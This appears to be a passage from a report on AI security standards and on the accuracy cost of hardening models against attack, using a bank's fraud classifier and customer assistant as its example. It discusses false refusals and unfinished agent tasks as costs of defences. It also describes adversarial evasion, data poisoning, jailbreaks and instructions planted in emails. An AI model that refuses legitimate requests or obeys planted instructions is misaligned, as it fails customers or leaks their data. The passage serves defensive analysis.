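| 5.1.3-1 | Required to analyse threats; recommended to cover AI-specific attacks and review the analysis regularly | Threat modelling |
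| 5.1.3-1.3 | Required | Choose controls in light of considerations that include their cost and the corporate risk tolerance |
| 5.2.3-3 | Required | Re-run evaluations on released models before using them |
| 5.2.5-1 and 5.2.5-2 | Required | The developer tests before release, and the operator before deployment |
| 5.2.5-2.1 | Recommended | Use independent security testers with relevant skills |
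| 5.2.5-3 | Recommended | The developer shares its test findings with the operator |

Together, ETSI provisions 5.1.2-2 and 5.1.3-1.3 require the bank to defend the classifier as far as the bank thinks worthwhile, which is NIST's position in firmer language. Provision 5.1.2-2 is very demanding on its own, because a classifier that lets 35% of disguised frauds through does not "withstand" attack in the everyday sense, and no known defence would bring the figure to zero. But ETSI also accepts that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems after an organisation has applied its controls, and provision 5.1.3-1.3 lets the operator take cost and its own risk tolerance into account.

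The heading of ETSI's principle 2 refers to designing for security "as well as functionality and performance", but the provisions under it deal almost entirely with security. The exception is 5.1.2-1, which puts the business need and the security risks in one assessment, where a bank could record its reasoning about declined customers. Provision 5.1.3-1.2 mentions a tension between function and security, but it concerns unused features, such as the image input of a model that only receives text. These can be removed without losing any function that people use. It is harder to decide whether to use a defence that causes the model to decline honest customers, and no provision requires the bank to measure accuracy again after hardening the model.

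The examples given for threat modelling also suit the classifier badly. They are data poisoning and two attacks that extract information about the training data. Evasion is not listed, although it fits ETSI's definition of an adversarial attack and the words "such as" allow for other examples. A bank that copied only these three examples into its threat model would omit evasion, the attack it faces every day.

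ETSI's implementation guide, TR 104 128 (ETSI, 2025), includes a scenario close to the bank's case. A mid-size software company takes an openly available classification model, trains it further and hosts it as a fraud detection service. The guide recommends staff training that covers evasion as well as poisoning and other attacks, which partly makes up for the omission. If the bank builds such a supplier's model into its payment system, the supplier is the developer in ETSI's terms and the bank is the system operator. The supplier then has to tell the bank about threats it cannot resolve, and the bank has to repeat the evaluations itself.

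The guide doesn't explain how to verify conformity with each provision, so it is less clear what would convince an assessor. A separate specification, TS 104 216, is meant to cover this. It was still in development in January 2026, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a notice from the British technology trade association techUK. Under the standard itself, an assessor can ask for the threat analysis, the audit trail and evidence of testing at both companies. ETSI doesn't specify which attacks to test or how much effort the testing should involve, so the records may show a great deal of testing or very little.

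ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents the standard as supporting the AI Act's cybersecurity provisions. The standard may well help a company prepare, but a European Standard isn't automatically a harmonised one. Only a citation in the EU's Official Journal creates a presumption of compliance. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the harmonised standards for the Act.

### Article 15 and the duty to record trade-offs

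Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout their life. The Act uses "robustness" in the general sense of resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It treats resistance to doctored inputs as part of cybersecurity. Article 15(5) requires providers to take measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning, adversarial examples and several other attacks. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A bank that builds its own loan model is therefore the model's provider.

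A provider could in theory read "appropriate" in Article 15 as setting three separate minimum levels, or one overall level at which more security makes up for less accuracy. The article doesn't settle which reading is right, but Article 9, on risk management, helps. It requires the provider to consider how the Act's requirements affect one another when applied together, and to aim for an appropriate balance in meeting them. The provider also has to test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Under Annex IV, the technical documentation must include any decisions about trade-offs between technical solutions that the provider adopted to meet the requirements, along with test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

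These provisions close a gap in NIST's framework, which lets a bank set its tolerance after the tests. The bank will now have to set thresholds for its loan model before testing it. Suppose some applicants falsify their income and debts to get a loan, and the bank hardens the model against this. The hardened model catches more falsified applications, but it also turns down honest people with irregular earnings more often. The bank's file will have to contain the thresholds, the results for both groups and its reasons for accepting the trade-off. A regulator who disagrees with the balance could then object to specific points in the file.

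However, an outside assessor might not see the technical documentation before release, because providers of systems that assess creditworthiness carry out the conformity assessment themselves under the Act. The authorities can ask for the documentation later, and for a bank the authority will usually be its financial supervisor. Smaller suppliers may also use a simplified form for the documentation under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026. A bank that buys from one of them might ask in the contract for the full test results.

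The amending regulation postponed the date on which Articles 9 and 15 apply but left their wording unchanged. The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note from the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. The loan model counts as a stand-alone system. One reason for the postponement, given in the recitals of the amending regulation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), was the "delayed preparation" of the standards, which had made compliance more burdensome than legislators expected.

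A less noticed amendment concerns products that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of hardware and software products. A high-risk AI system that meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law is now deemed to comply with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, so suppliers don't have to prove the same thing twice. But the rule covers only cybersecurity, so a supplier of loan-scoring software might deal with attacks in one compliance project and accuracy in another. Article 9 would still require the supplier to balance the two, which means coordinating the projects.

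None of this applies to the fraud classifier, because of the exception for systems that detect financial fraud. That exception may be hard to apply if a bank uses one model to flag suspicious loan applications and then uses its score in the decision to lend, which looks like both fraud detection and credit assessment. The Commission has published draft guidelines on classification, which Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes as detailed guidance on the thresholds for high-risk status. A bank with a mixed model should settle its classification before deciding that Article 15 doesn't apply.

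### The standards meant to define "appropriate"

Harmonised standards are supposed to define "appropriate" in terms a provider can test. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews a standard after CEN and CENELEC publish it and, if it reflects the law accurately, has it cited in the Official Journal.

EN 18286, on quality management, is so far the only standard for high-risk systems to complete this process. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It changes rather little for the trade-off between accuracy and protection, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announces that it "changes everything". It sets requirements for how a provider organises its work, much as ISO/IEC 42001 does. Following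 it creates no presumption that the provider's model is accurate enough or hard enough to fool.

The draft European standard prEN 18282, published for comment as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), covers cybersecurity and supports Article 15(5). It treats testing in more detail than the NIST and ETSI documents described so far. Its clause on testing has separate parts for poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality and red teaming. The part on adversarial attacks covers which attacks are relevant, how to design and run the tests, and what to assume about the attacker's knowledge. Another part covers acceptance criteria. The stated scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a security goal.

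The free sample of the draft ends in the definitions, so it does not show whether those criteria amount to a pass mark. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the draft, lists prices from €149.80. The introduction suggests flexibility. In it, CEN-CENELEC writes that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, that the effect of a measure depends on circumstances such as operational constraints, and that a provider may use other measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if it justifies them in its technical documentation. A bank could probably use this to defend a weaker form of hardening that lets it decline fewer customers. The introduction lists accuracy among the things that an attack can damage, but does not mention that a defence can damage it too.

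The draft describes an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation". For a financial model, this excludes a payment whose amount a criminal has raised tenfold. The draft's wider definition of model evasion would include that payment, because it covers any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. A tester who uses only the narrower definition could report a thorough adversarial test without trying the payments that earn criminals the most.

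CEN-CENELEC allows the draft to be applied to systems that are not high-risk, so the bank could choose to use it for the fraud classifier. This might be sensible because the testing clause covers the attacks the classifier faces, and the documentation clause would give an auditor a record of threats, measures and tests in a standard order.

The standard for accuracy and robustness is separate from the cybersecurity standard and further behind. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists a draft called "Accuracy and robustness", prEN 18229-2, for January 2027. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, from a project that follows European standardisation, lists accuracy on its own as Part 4, so the committee may have divided the material again. Either way, Article 15 names accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in one sentence, but the standards meant to explain it will not cover all three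 together, and the working group responsible for accuracy is not the one drafting the cybersecurity standard.

Accuracy and cybersecurity have separate standards, which is understandable because an expert on measuring error rates may know little about attackers. But a provider could meet each standard with a different version of its model unless somebody requires both tests on the same version. A rule requiring this would fit naturally in the draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, published for comment in May 2026 as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The cybersecurity draft sets up no risk management system of its own, so its findings go into the provider's general one. If that system only requires checking whether each risk is acceptable on its own, the provider could again fail to weigh the declined customers against the doctored applications.

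CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set a target of the last quarter of 2026 for the standards and assigned six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts to finish. The cybersecurity draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026. The listing in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) planned publication for 12 January 2027, after which the Commission still has to review it. A provider who has to comply by December 2027 may have to design and test a model before the last standards are final. Until then, the provider can use national guidance, such as the cybersecurity guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, which has a section on protection against adversarial attacks. Following the guide creates no presumption of compliance.

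### The code for general-purpose models

The bank's customer assistant probably runs on a general-purpose model from an outside supplier. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models of this kind, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", to conduct and document adversarial testing. Providers can show that they have done so by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

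Signatories to the code commit to safety measures that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. They write a framework with their own risk tiers and criteria for accepting a risk, evaluate the model against it and report the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The supplier sets the threshold, as under NIST's framework, but under the code a regulator receives the threshold and the reasons for it, and can ask why the supplier considers it sufficient.

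This is only partly reassuring for the bank. The risks that signatories always have to assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An email with a planted instruction that makes the assistant reveal one customer's balance is very different from these. The code also sets no limit on false refusals, so the bank has to test its own system for both planted instructions and false refusals.

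### The fraud classifier under each document

In the table, the bank wants to release the hardened classifier. It runs the model itself and has told its auditor which documents it follows.

| Document | Standing for this classifier | Adversarial testing | Conflict with accuracy or usability | Who sets the pass mark | What an assessor sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 | Voluntary | Evaluate and document security and resilience | Expects trade-offs in general; does not spell out this one | The bank | Risk tolerance, test results and the decision to deploy |
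| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary; certifiable | Only if the bank's own risk assessment calls for it | No rule for weighing one against the other | The bank, in its risk criteria | Risk assessment, statement of applicability, records of controls |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Voluntary guidance | No set test | A remedy may bring new risks, which the bank should weigh | The bank | Whatever risk records the bank keeps |
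| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Voluntary; neural networks only | Statistical, empirical or formal methods | A robustness result needs a separate accuracy test beside it | The bank, in its robustness goals | Test results or a proof of a stated property |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Voluntary | No set test; supplies a list of qualities to measure | Lists correctness, robustness and security separately | The bank, or buyer and supplier by contract | Measurements under the chosen headings |
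| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance, in draft in May 2026 | Guidance on threats to AI systems | Open until the final text | The bank | Nothing it can certify |
| ETSI EN 304 223 and the UK code | Voluntary | Required before release and deployment; independent testers recommended | No provision on lost accuracy; cost and risk tolerance may limit controls | The bank | Threat analysis, audit trail, evidence of testing |
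| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Not binding, because of the exception for fraud detection | For high-risk systems: tests against thresholds set beforehand | The provider has to seek a balance and record trade-offs | The provider, subject to the authorities | Technical documentation with signed test reports |
| prEN 18282 | Draft; the bank may use it by choice | Poisoning, adversarial, confidentiality and red-team tests | The introduction allows for operational constraints | Depends on the acceptance criteria, in the paid text | Records of threats, risks, measures and tests |
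| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Does not apply; the classifier is not a general-purpose model | For models with systemic risk: evaluations and attack-resistant safeguards | No limit on false refusals | The model's provider, which reports to the AI Office | The provider's framework and model report |

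## Why resistance to attack can cost a classifier accuracy

Adversarial training makes a classifier rely less on clues that an attacker can fake. Many of those clues also help it classify ordinary inputs, so it makes more mistakes on those inputs. A bank that has to set its own limits needs to know how large this loss is and whether a better supplier could avoid it.

Researchers have measured this loss of accuracy mostly on images. On a standard benchmark, the best hardened model classifies 93.7% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best non-hardened model, and it still misclassifies about a quarter of attacked images. Researchers disagree about whether such losses are inherent. The answer depends largely on whether an attacker's changes can make one class of input look like another, which seems more likely in payment fraud than in photographs.

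### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make its average error on known examples as small as possible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added an attacker to this procedure and wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

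Here x is an input, such as a payment, and y is its correct label, such as "fraud". θ stands for the model's parameters, δ is the attacker's change to the input, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and E is the average over all pairs of inputs and labels.

For each example, the inner "max" part of the formula searches for the permitted change that makes the current model's answer worst, which is an attack on that model. The outer "min" part then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on these attacked examples. The attack has to start again after every adjustment, because a change that fooled the previous version may not fool the new one.

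Nobody can try every change in S, so Mądry and colleagues search for one that makes the loss large, using projected gradient descent. This method calculates which way to move each number in the input to increase the loss, moves each a small step that way, and pulls the input back if the total change falls outside S. It repeats this several times for each example, which makes training slow. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the computation for a training step with a ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary training step.

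The loss of accuracy depends heavily on S. In image research, S usually lets the attacker change every colour value in the picture by up to a fixed amount. With an attack size of 8/255, each value can change by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained networks against attacks of several sizes on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks.

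| Attack size in training and testing | Clean accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

The ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 92.20%. At the largest attack size, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by nearly 13 points and raised robust accuracy by 42 points. A bank should work out what criminals can change before it hardens a model, because protecting against changes they can't make may reduce accuracy without preventing any fraud.

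Training a classifier to resist attack does not always reduce its accuracy on clean images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Tsipras and colleagues found that training against a mild attack barely changed clean accuracy, which was 99.36% with that training and 99.31% without it. With few training examples, it could improve accuracy noticeably, because the attacked copies served as extra training data. The benefit shrank as the training set grew, and on the full CIFAR-10 set the training reduced accuracy.

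Developers can also choose a point between ordinary training and training only on attacked images. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on half ordinary and half attacked images at 8/255, clean accuracy recovered to 84.72% and robust accuracy fell to 37.56%. TRADES, a training method from 2019, lets developers adjust this balance. It adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for how much the model's output changes when an attacker alters the input, and a setting called β sets the penalty's weight.

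A higher β does not always bring more protection. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tried three values of β on a subset of ImageNet, a large image collection. Raising β from 1 to 3 lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points and raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points. Raising it to 6 lowered clean accuracy by another 1.8 points without improving robust accuracy. If a supplier has tried only one value, the bank can't tell whether a lower one would have protected it just as well.

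### An example in which the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues also constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust, no matter how much data it trains on. Each record belongs to one of two equally common classes, +1 and −1, and contains one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature is either +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time. Each weak feature is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η in class +1 and −η in class −1.

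With d = 10,000 weak features and η = 3/√d = 0.03, the sign of any one feature matches the class only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 is very informative, because averaging shrinks the standard deviation to 1/√d, or 0.01, while the mean stays 0.03 from zero. The average has the wrong sign only if it falls at least three standard deviations from its mean, so a classifier that uses this sign is right about 99.9% of the time.

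Suppose an attacker can shift every feature by 2η, or 0.06. Shifting each weak feature towards the wrong class moves its mean from 0.03 to −0.03, so their average nearly always has the wrong sign and the classifier's accuracy drops to about 0.1%. The same shift only moves the strong feature from 1 to 0.94, without changing its sign. A classifier that uses the strong feature alone is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. In this problem, robustness lowers clean accuracy by about five points.

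Tsipras and colleagues prove that no cleverer classifier escapes the conflict. If a classifier's clean error rate is at most e, its robust accuracy against this attacker is at most

p / (1 − p) × e

where p is how often the strong feature is right. With p = 0.95, the multiplier is 19.

| Clean accuracy | Clean error rate | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 95% |
| 96% | 4% | 76% |
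| 99% | 1% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.9% |

Both classifiers in the example are within the table's limits. The one that uses the strong feature exactly reaches the limit in the top row, and the one that averages the weak features has a robust accuracy of 0.1%, below its limit of 1.9%.

The multiplier comes from records whose features disagree, for example when the strong feature points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. Without an attack, this happens when the strong feature is wrong, in 5% of records, and the correct answer is −1. Under attack, the weak features point the wrong way, so they disagree with the strong feature whenever it is right, in 95% of records, and the correct answer is +1. The records look the same in both cases, so the classifier has to give the same answer. If it follows the weak features, it avoids errors on 5% of records without an attack but makes errors on 95% under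 attack, which is 19 times as many.

For a simple linear classifier, Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training on such data gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training instead produces a classifier that relies on the strong feature and gives the weak features no weight.

A card payment offers a similar mixture of clues, because a criminal can change the details of the payment much more easily than the account's history. The hour, the amount and the type of shop each reveal little, but a model that combines many such details may do very well until criminals learn to imitate a normal purchase. A hardened model relies more on the account's history, so it may misjudge honest customers whose history is short or unusual. The multiplier of 19 would not apply, since fraud is rare and honest customers do not disguise their payments, but the bank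 would face the same kind of conflict between accuracy and resistance to attack.

### Data on which a classifier can have both

Yang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for images after measuring how far apart the classes lie in four collections. In CIFAR-10, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in at least one value. The usual attack can change each value by at most 0.031, about a seventh of that distance. The classes in the other three collections were also well separated after the researchers removed a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

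If the classes lie at least 2r apart, a classifier can be both accurate and robust to any attack that moves an input by less than r. One such classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. After the attack, the input is still within r of its own class and more than r away from every other class, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

The proof does not show how to train such a classifier. It assumes that the classifier can measure the distance to every possible member of each class, but a developer has only a sample. Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that current training methods fail to carry robustness over from that sample to new images. Their adversarially trained network classified about 93% of the CIFAR-10 training images correctly under attack, but only 44% of the test images.

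If poor generalisation causes much of the accuracy loss, better generalisation should reduce it. Yang and colleagues tested this with dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. On photographs of house numbers, adding dropout to TRADES raised clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. This narrowed the gap in clean accuracy with the ordinary network, which scored 96.66%, but did not close it.

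Extra data can help in the same way. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) describes an artificial problem in which the accuracy gap between robust and ordinary training shrinks as the training set grows. The extra examples don't need human labels. In robust self-training, a developer trains an ordinary model on the labelled data, uses it to label a large unlabelled set, and then trains a robust model on both. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan et al., 2020) proves that this method eliminates the trade-off in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. On CIFAR-10, the method improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training at every training set size tested.

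The proof assumes that some linear predictor makes no errors, with or without an attack. The practical method also depends on the ordinary model labelling the extra data well. A bank has plenty of unlabelled payments, but its ordinary classifier misses many disguised frauds. If it labels those frauds as honest, the robust model will learn to miss them too.

### Whether the trade-off is inherent

The two theorems are compatible because they concern different data. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, the classes overlap and the attacker can shift the weak features by the whole distance between the class means. Yang and colleagues assume that the classes do not overlap and that the attacker can move an input less than half the distance between them. The dispute over images is therefore partly a factual one about which assumptions fit images better.

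For images, the evidence mostly supports Yang and colleagues, but work by Bartoldson and colleagues complicates this. Bartoldson's team attacked their best network on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and showed the 2,629 it got wrong to three team members and to GPT-4, a language model that can read images. From these answers, they judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because the object in the label was no longer clearly recognisable. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network.

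A small change to the colour values can therefore sometimes move a picture into another class, even if no picture of that class in the collection is close to it. Yang and colleagues' measurements would not reveal such cases because they compared existing images. The human study was small, and its images are only 32 pixels wide, so the share of invalid images may be quite different for larger photographs. But if an attack can make even 7% of the test images invalid, no classifier can reach 100% robust accuracy on this test, and part of the measured shortfall comes from a fault in the test.

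*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) had already made a similar point against the example of Tsipras and colleagues, arguing that its attacker does not produce proper adversarial examples. The attacker shifts the weak features to follow the pattern of the other class, so one could say that the correct answer has changed and the classifier is right to change its prediction.

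This objection is reasonable for pictures, since a picture that everyone takes for a dog is arguably a picture of a dog. It doesn't work for payments, because whether a payment is fraud depends on who paid, not on how the record looks. A purchase with a stolen card is still fraud even if the criminal makes it look exactly like the owner's weekly shopping. If a disguised fraud and an honest payment produce identical records, any classifier that catches the fraud will also block the honest payment. For a fraud classifier, some of the trade-off is therefore inherent in the data the bank collects, although poor training may add to it.

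The bank can adapt Yang and colleagues' measurement to estimate how much it could improve accuracy without losing robustness. For each known fraud, it would look for the most similar honest payment after allowing for every change a criminal could feasibly make. If the frauds remain clearly different from honest payments, a better training method may recover the lost accuracy. If many frauds can be made to match honest payments, the bank needs information criminals cannot easily fake, such as a confirmation from the customer's own phone. Yang and colleagues caution that identifying criminal activity requires a much broader notion of robustness than the one they studied.

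### The gap on current benchmarks

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests published image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. If someone has found a stronger attack on a model, RobustBench lists the lower score. The table's figures for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) are from RobustBench as of April 2026. The figures for ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 hardened models with ordinary ones.

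| Test | Model | Attack size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary network | 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training, 2017 | 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES, 2019 | about 8/255 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | Top entry, 2024 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixedNUTS, 2024 | 8/255 | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | Top entry, 2023 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
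| CIFAR-100 | MixedNUTS, 2024 | 8/255 | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| ImageNet | MeanSparse, 2024 | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The ImageNet score may be slightly too high. The model's developers used a method called MeanSparse, and a stronger attack lowered a MeanSparse model's score on CIFAR-10 from 75.28% to 73.10%. RobustBench uses the lower figure, which puts that CIFAR-10 model in second place.

Clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 both rose considerably between 2017 and 2024, so much of the early loss of accuracy was due to weak methods. MixedNUTS, which combines the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one, supports this conclusion. On CIFAR-100, it is nearly 8 points more accurate than the top entry on ordinary images and less than 1 point worse under attack. However, it also used extra training data, so the mixing may not account for the whole gain, and it requires running two networks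 on every input.

Progress on the leaderboard has since slowed or stopped. In July 2026, Bunzel found that the newest model on RobustBench still dated from 2024.

The size of the remaining gap depends on which models are compared. The top CIFAR-10 entry is only 1.1 points less accurate than the leaderboard's ordinary network, but that network is much smaller. The entry is 5.8 points less accurate than the best ordinary model Bunzel lists, which scores 99.50%. Bunzel also compared hardened models with ordinary ones of the same design, where published figures allowed it. At the attack sizes in the table, the hardened models were less accurate by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages include many old models, so they probably overstate how much accuracy a careful developer would lose today.

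Bunzel points out that papers on hardened models almost never report the accuracy of an ordinary counterpart. A reader who learns that a robust model is 84% accurate can't tell whether hardening lowered its accuracy by 2 percentage points or 10. The bank has the same problem with a supplier's brochure, and should ask for the same model's accuracy without hardening.

Raising robust accuracy has also come to require large amounts of data and computation. To build the top CIFAR-10 entry, Bartoldson and colleagues added 300 million computer-generated images to the dataset's 50,000 training images and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They also trained many smaller networks to estimate how robustness grows with model size, the amount of data and its quality. They found that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with less than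 a third as many parameters beat it by about 1 point with the same amount of computation.

By the same estimates, scale alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on this test will level off near 90%, close to the average they estimated for people. Reaching that level with current methods would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. This figure is extrapolated from runs about a billion times smaller, so it is very uncertain, but it would have to be far too high for the plan to be practical.

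*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also found that robustness grows slowly with scale. Across 36 vision models, ten times as much training data reduced attack success by about 3.2% on average, and a model ten times as large reduced it by about 13.4%. The attackers in these tests could not see inside the models, and the attacks included masks and general image corruption, so the results are not comparable with RobustBench scores. They do suggest that a buyer should not expect a model to resist attack merely because its developer trained it on a lot of data.

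In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation for the slow progress. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network classified it as, for example, a cat with more than 90% confidence. They then measured how many independent directions these images varied in. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and for an ordinary network the images varied in about 3,060 directions. Real photographs of one class vary in only about 10 by the same measure. The images that the network confidently classifies as cats therefore extend in almost every direction in the space of possible images, so a picture of a truck is never far from one of them.

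Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had fewer such directions, as Salvatore and colleagues had predicted. Even the most robust network still had far more than real photographs do. The researchers support this correlation with a calculation for a simplified geometric shape, but it does not prove that reducing the number of directions would make a network robust. If they are right, adversarial training has to correct a network's behaviour over a vast range of inputs unlike any ordinary photograph, which would help explain why the training needs so much data.

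None of these figures predicts how much accuracy a hardened fraud classifier will lose. Payment data has little in common with photographs, and criminals are not restricted to small changes. The bank has to measure the loss on its own data, using attacks that fraudsters could carry out against it.

### Unequal losses across classes and groups

An average loss of accuracy can fall mainly on a few people. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) describes two studies of this. In one, researchers found that accuracy and robustness differed between classes, particularly in adversarially trained models, and that reweighting the classes during training made overall performance worse. In the other, researchers found that adversarial training tends to create severe disparities in accuracy and robustness between groups of data. Both studies predate the models now at the top of RobustBench, so the disparities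 in newer models may be larger or smaller.

The example from Tsipras and colleagues shows how the whole loss of accuracy could fall on a small group. A classifier that averages the weak features is right about 99.9% of the time, both overall and on the 5% of records in which the strong feature is misleading. The robust classifier uses only the strong feature, so it gets all of those records wrong and all the others right. Overall accuracy drops by only about five points, but if the 5% were a recognisable group, such as customers who had recently moved to the country, accuracy for that group would drop from 99.9% to zero.

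Real models are unlikely to be so extreme, but the bank's invented figures could easily hide a milder case. Suppose that frequent travellers make 50,000 of the roughly one million honest payments. The original model blocks 1,000 of their payments (2%) and 4,000 of everyone else's. The hardened model blocks 4,000 of the travellers' payments (8%) and 6,000 of everyone else's. The overall rate of blocked honest payments doubles from 0.5% to 1%, as before, but the rate for travellers quadruples, while the rate for other customers rises by only half, from about 0.4% to 0.6%.

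Yang and colleagues warn that developers usually average test accuracy over all classes, so errors on a rare class may go unnoticed. They suggest the stricter aim of maintaining accuracy in each class. The bank would therefore count blocked payments for each group of customers under both models. It may be able to exempt travellers from the hardened model, continue to screen them with the original one, and ask them to confirm unusual payments by phone. This would avoid 3,000 of the 5,000 extra blocked payments. Criminals who learned of the exemption would try to pass as travellers, so the bank would have to test this arrangement against attack as well.

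## What protection costs the users of language models and agents

The bank can make its customer assistant harder to attack without making its answers any worse, but the protection has other drawbacks. The assistant may refuse a customer who asks how a common scam works, pass the question to a weaker model or give up on a task halfway through. It may also respond more slowly and need more computing power for each answer. The bank may even decide not to let it issue refunds at all, although that feature worked.

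Accuracy may not reflect these losses. Suppose the assistant answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the bank adds a filter that blocks 50 questions at random. Accuracy on the remaining 950 questions is still 90%, but customers now receive 855 correct answers instead of 900. The bank sees the loss only if it also counts the blocked questions.

### The defences and their costs

Vassilev and colleagues list many defences for language models but state what users could lose for only a few: rewriting inputs, running several versions of a prompt, restricting usage and removing material from the training data. The other losses in this table follow from how the defences work.

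| Defence | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones |
| Instructions and formatting | The operator tells the model to treat outside text with care, and marks where that text begins and ends | A slightly longer prompt |
| Input and output filters | A second model reads the request, the answer or both, and stops what looks harmful | False refusals, computing, sometimes delay |
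| Input rewriting | The system paraphrases each request before the model reads it | Computing, and sometimes a worse answer |
| Several runs per prompt | The system sends the model several altered copies of a prompt and combines the answers | Computing for every copy, and sometimes a worse answer |
| Usage restrictions | The operator limits the number of requests, the settings users can change or the detail of the output | Legitimate uses that need what the operator has limited |
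| Restricted permissions | The operator limits what an agent can read and do | Unfinished tasks and waits for human approval |
| Removing training material | The developer leaves out text that mainly teaches a harmful skill | Weaker performance on related legitimate work |

Some of these protections suit a bank badly. A paraphrase that drops a date or an amount from a complaint about a double charge can ruin the answer. Ten runs per prompt cost roughly ten times as much as one. Safety instructions are cheap enough to try first. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in its *System Card* (2026) that the safety instructions it uses on its own website improved how its Mythos 5.1 model handled harmful requests in tests.

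Filters are the most thoroughly measured of these defences. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can fool a filter too, and that it may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects. How much a filter burdens honest users depends heavily on how rare attacks are.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

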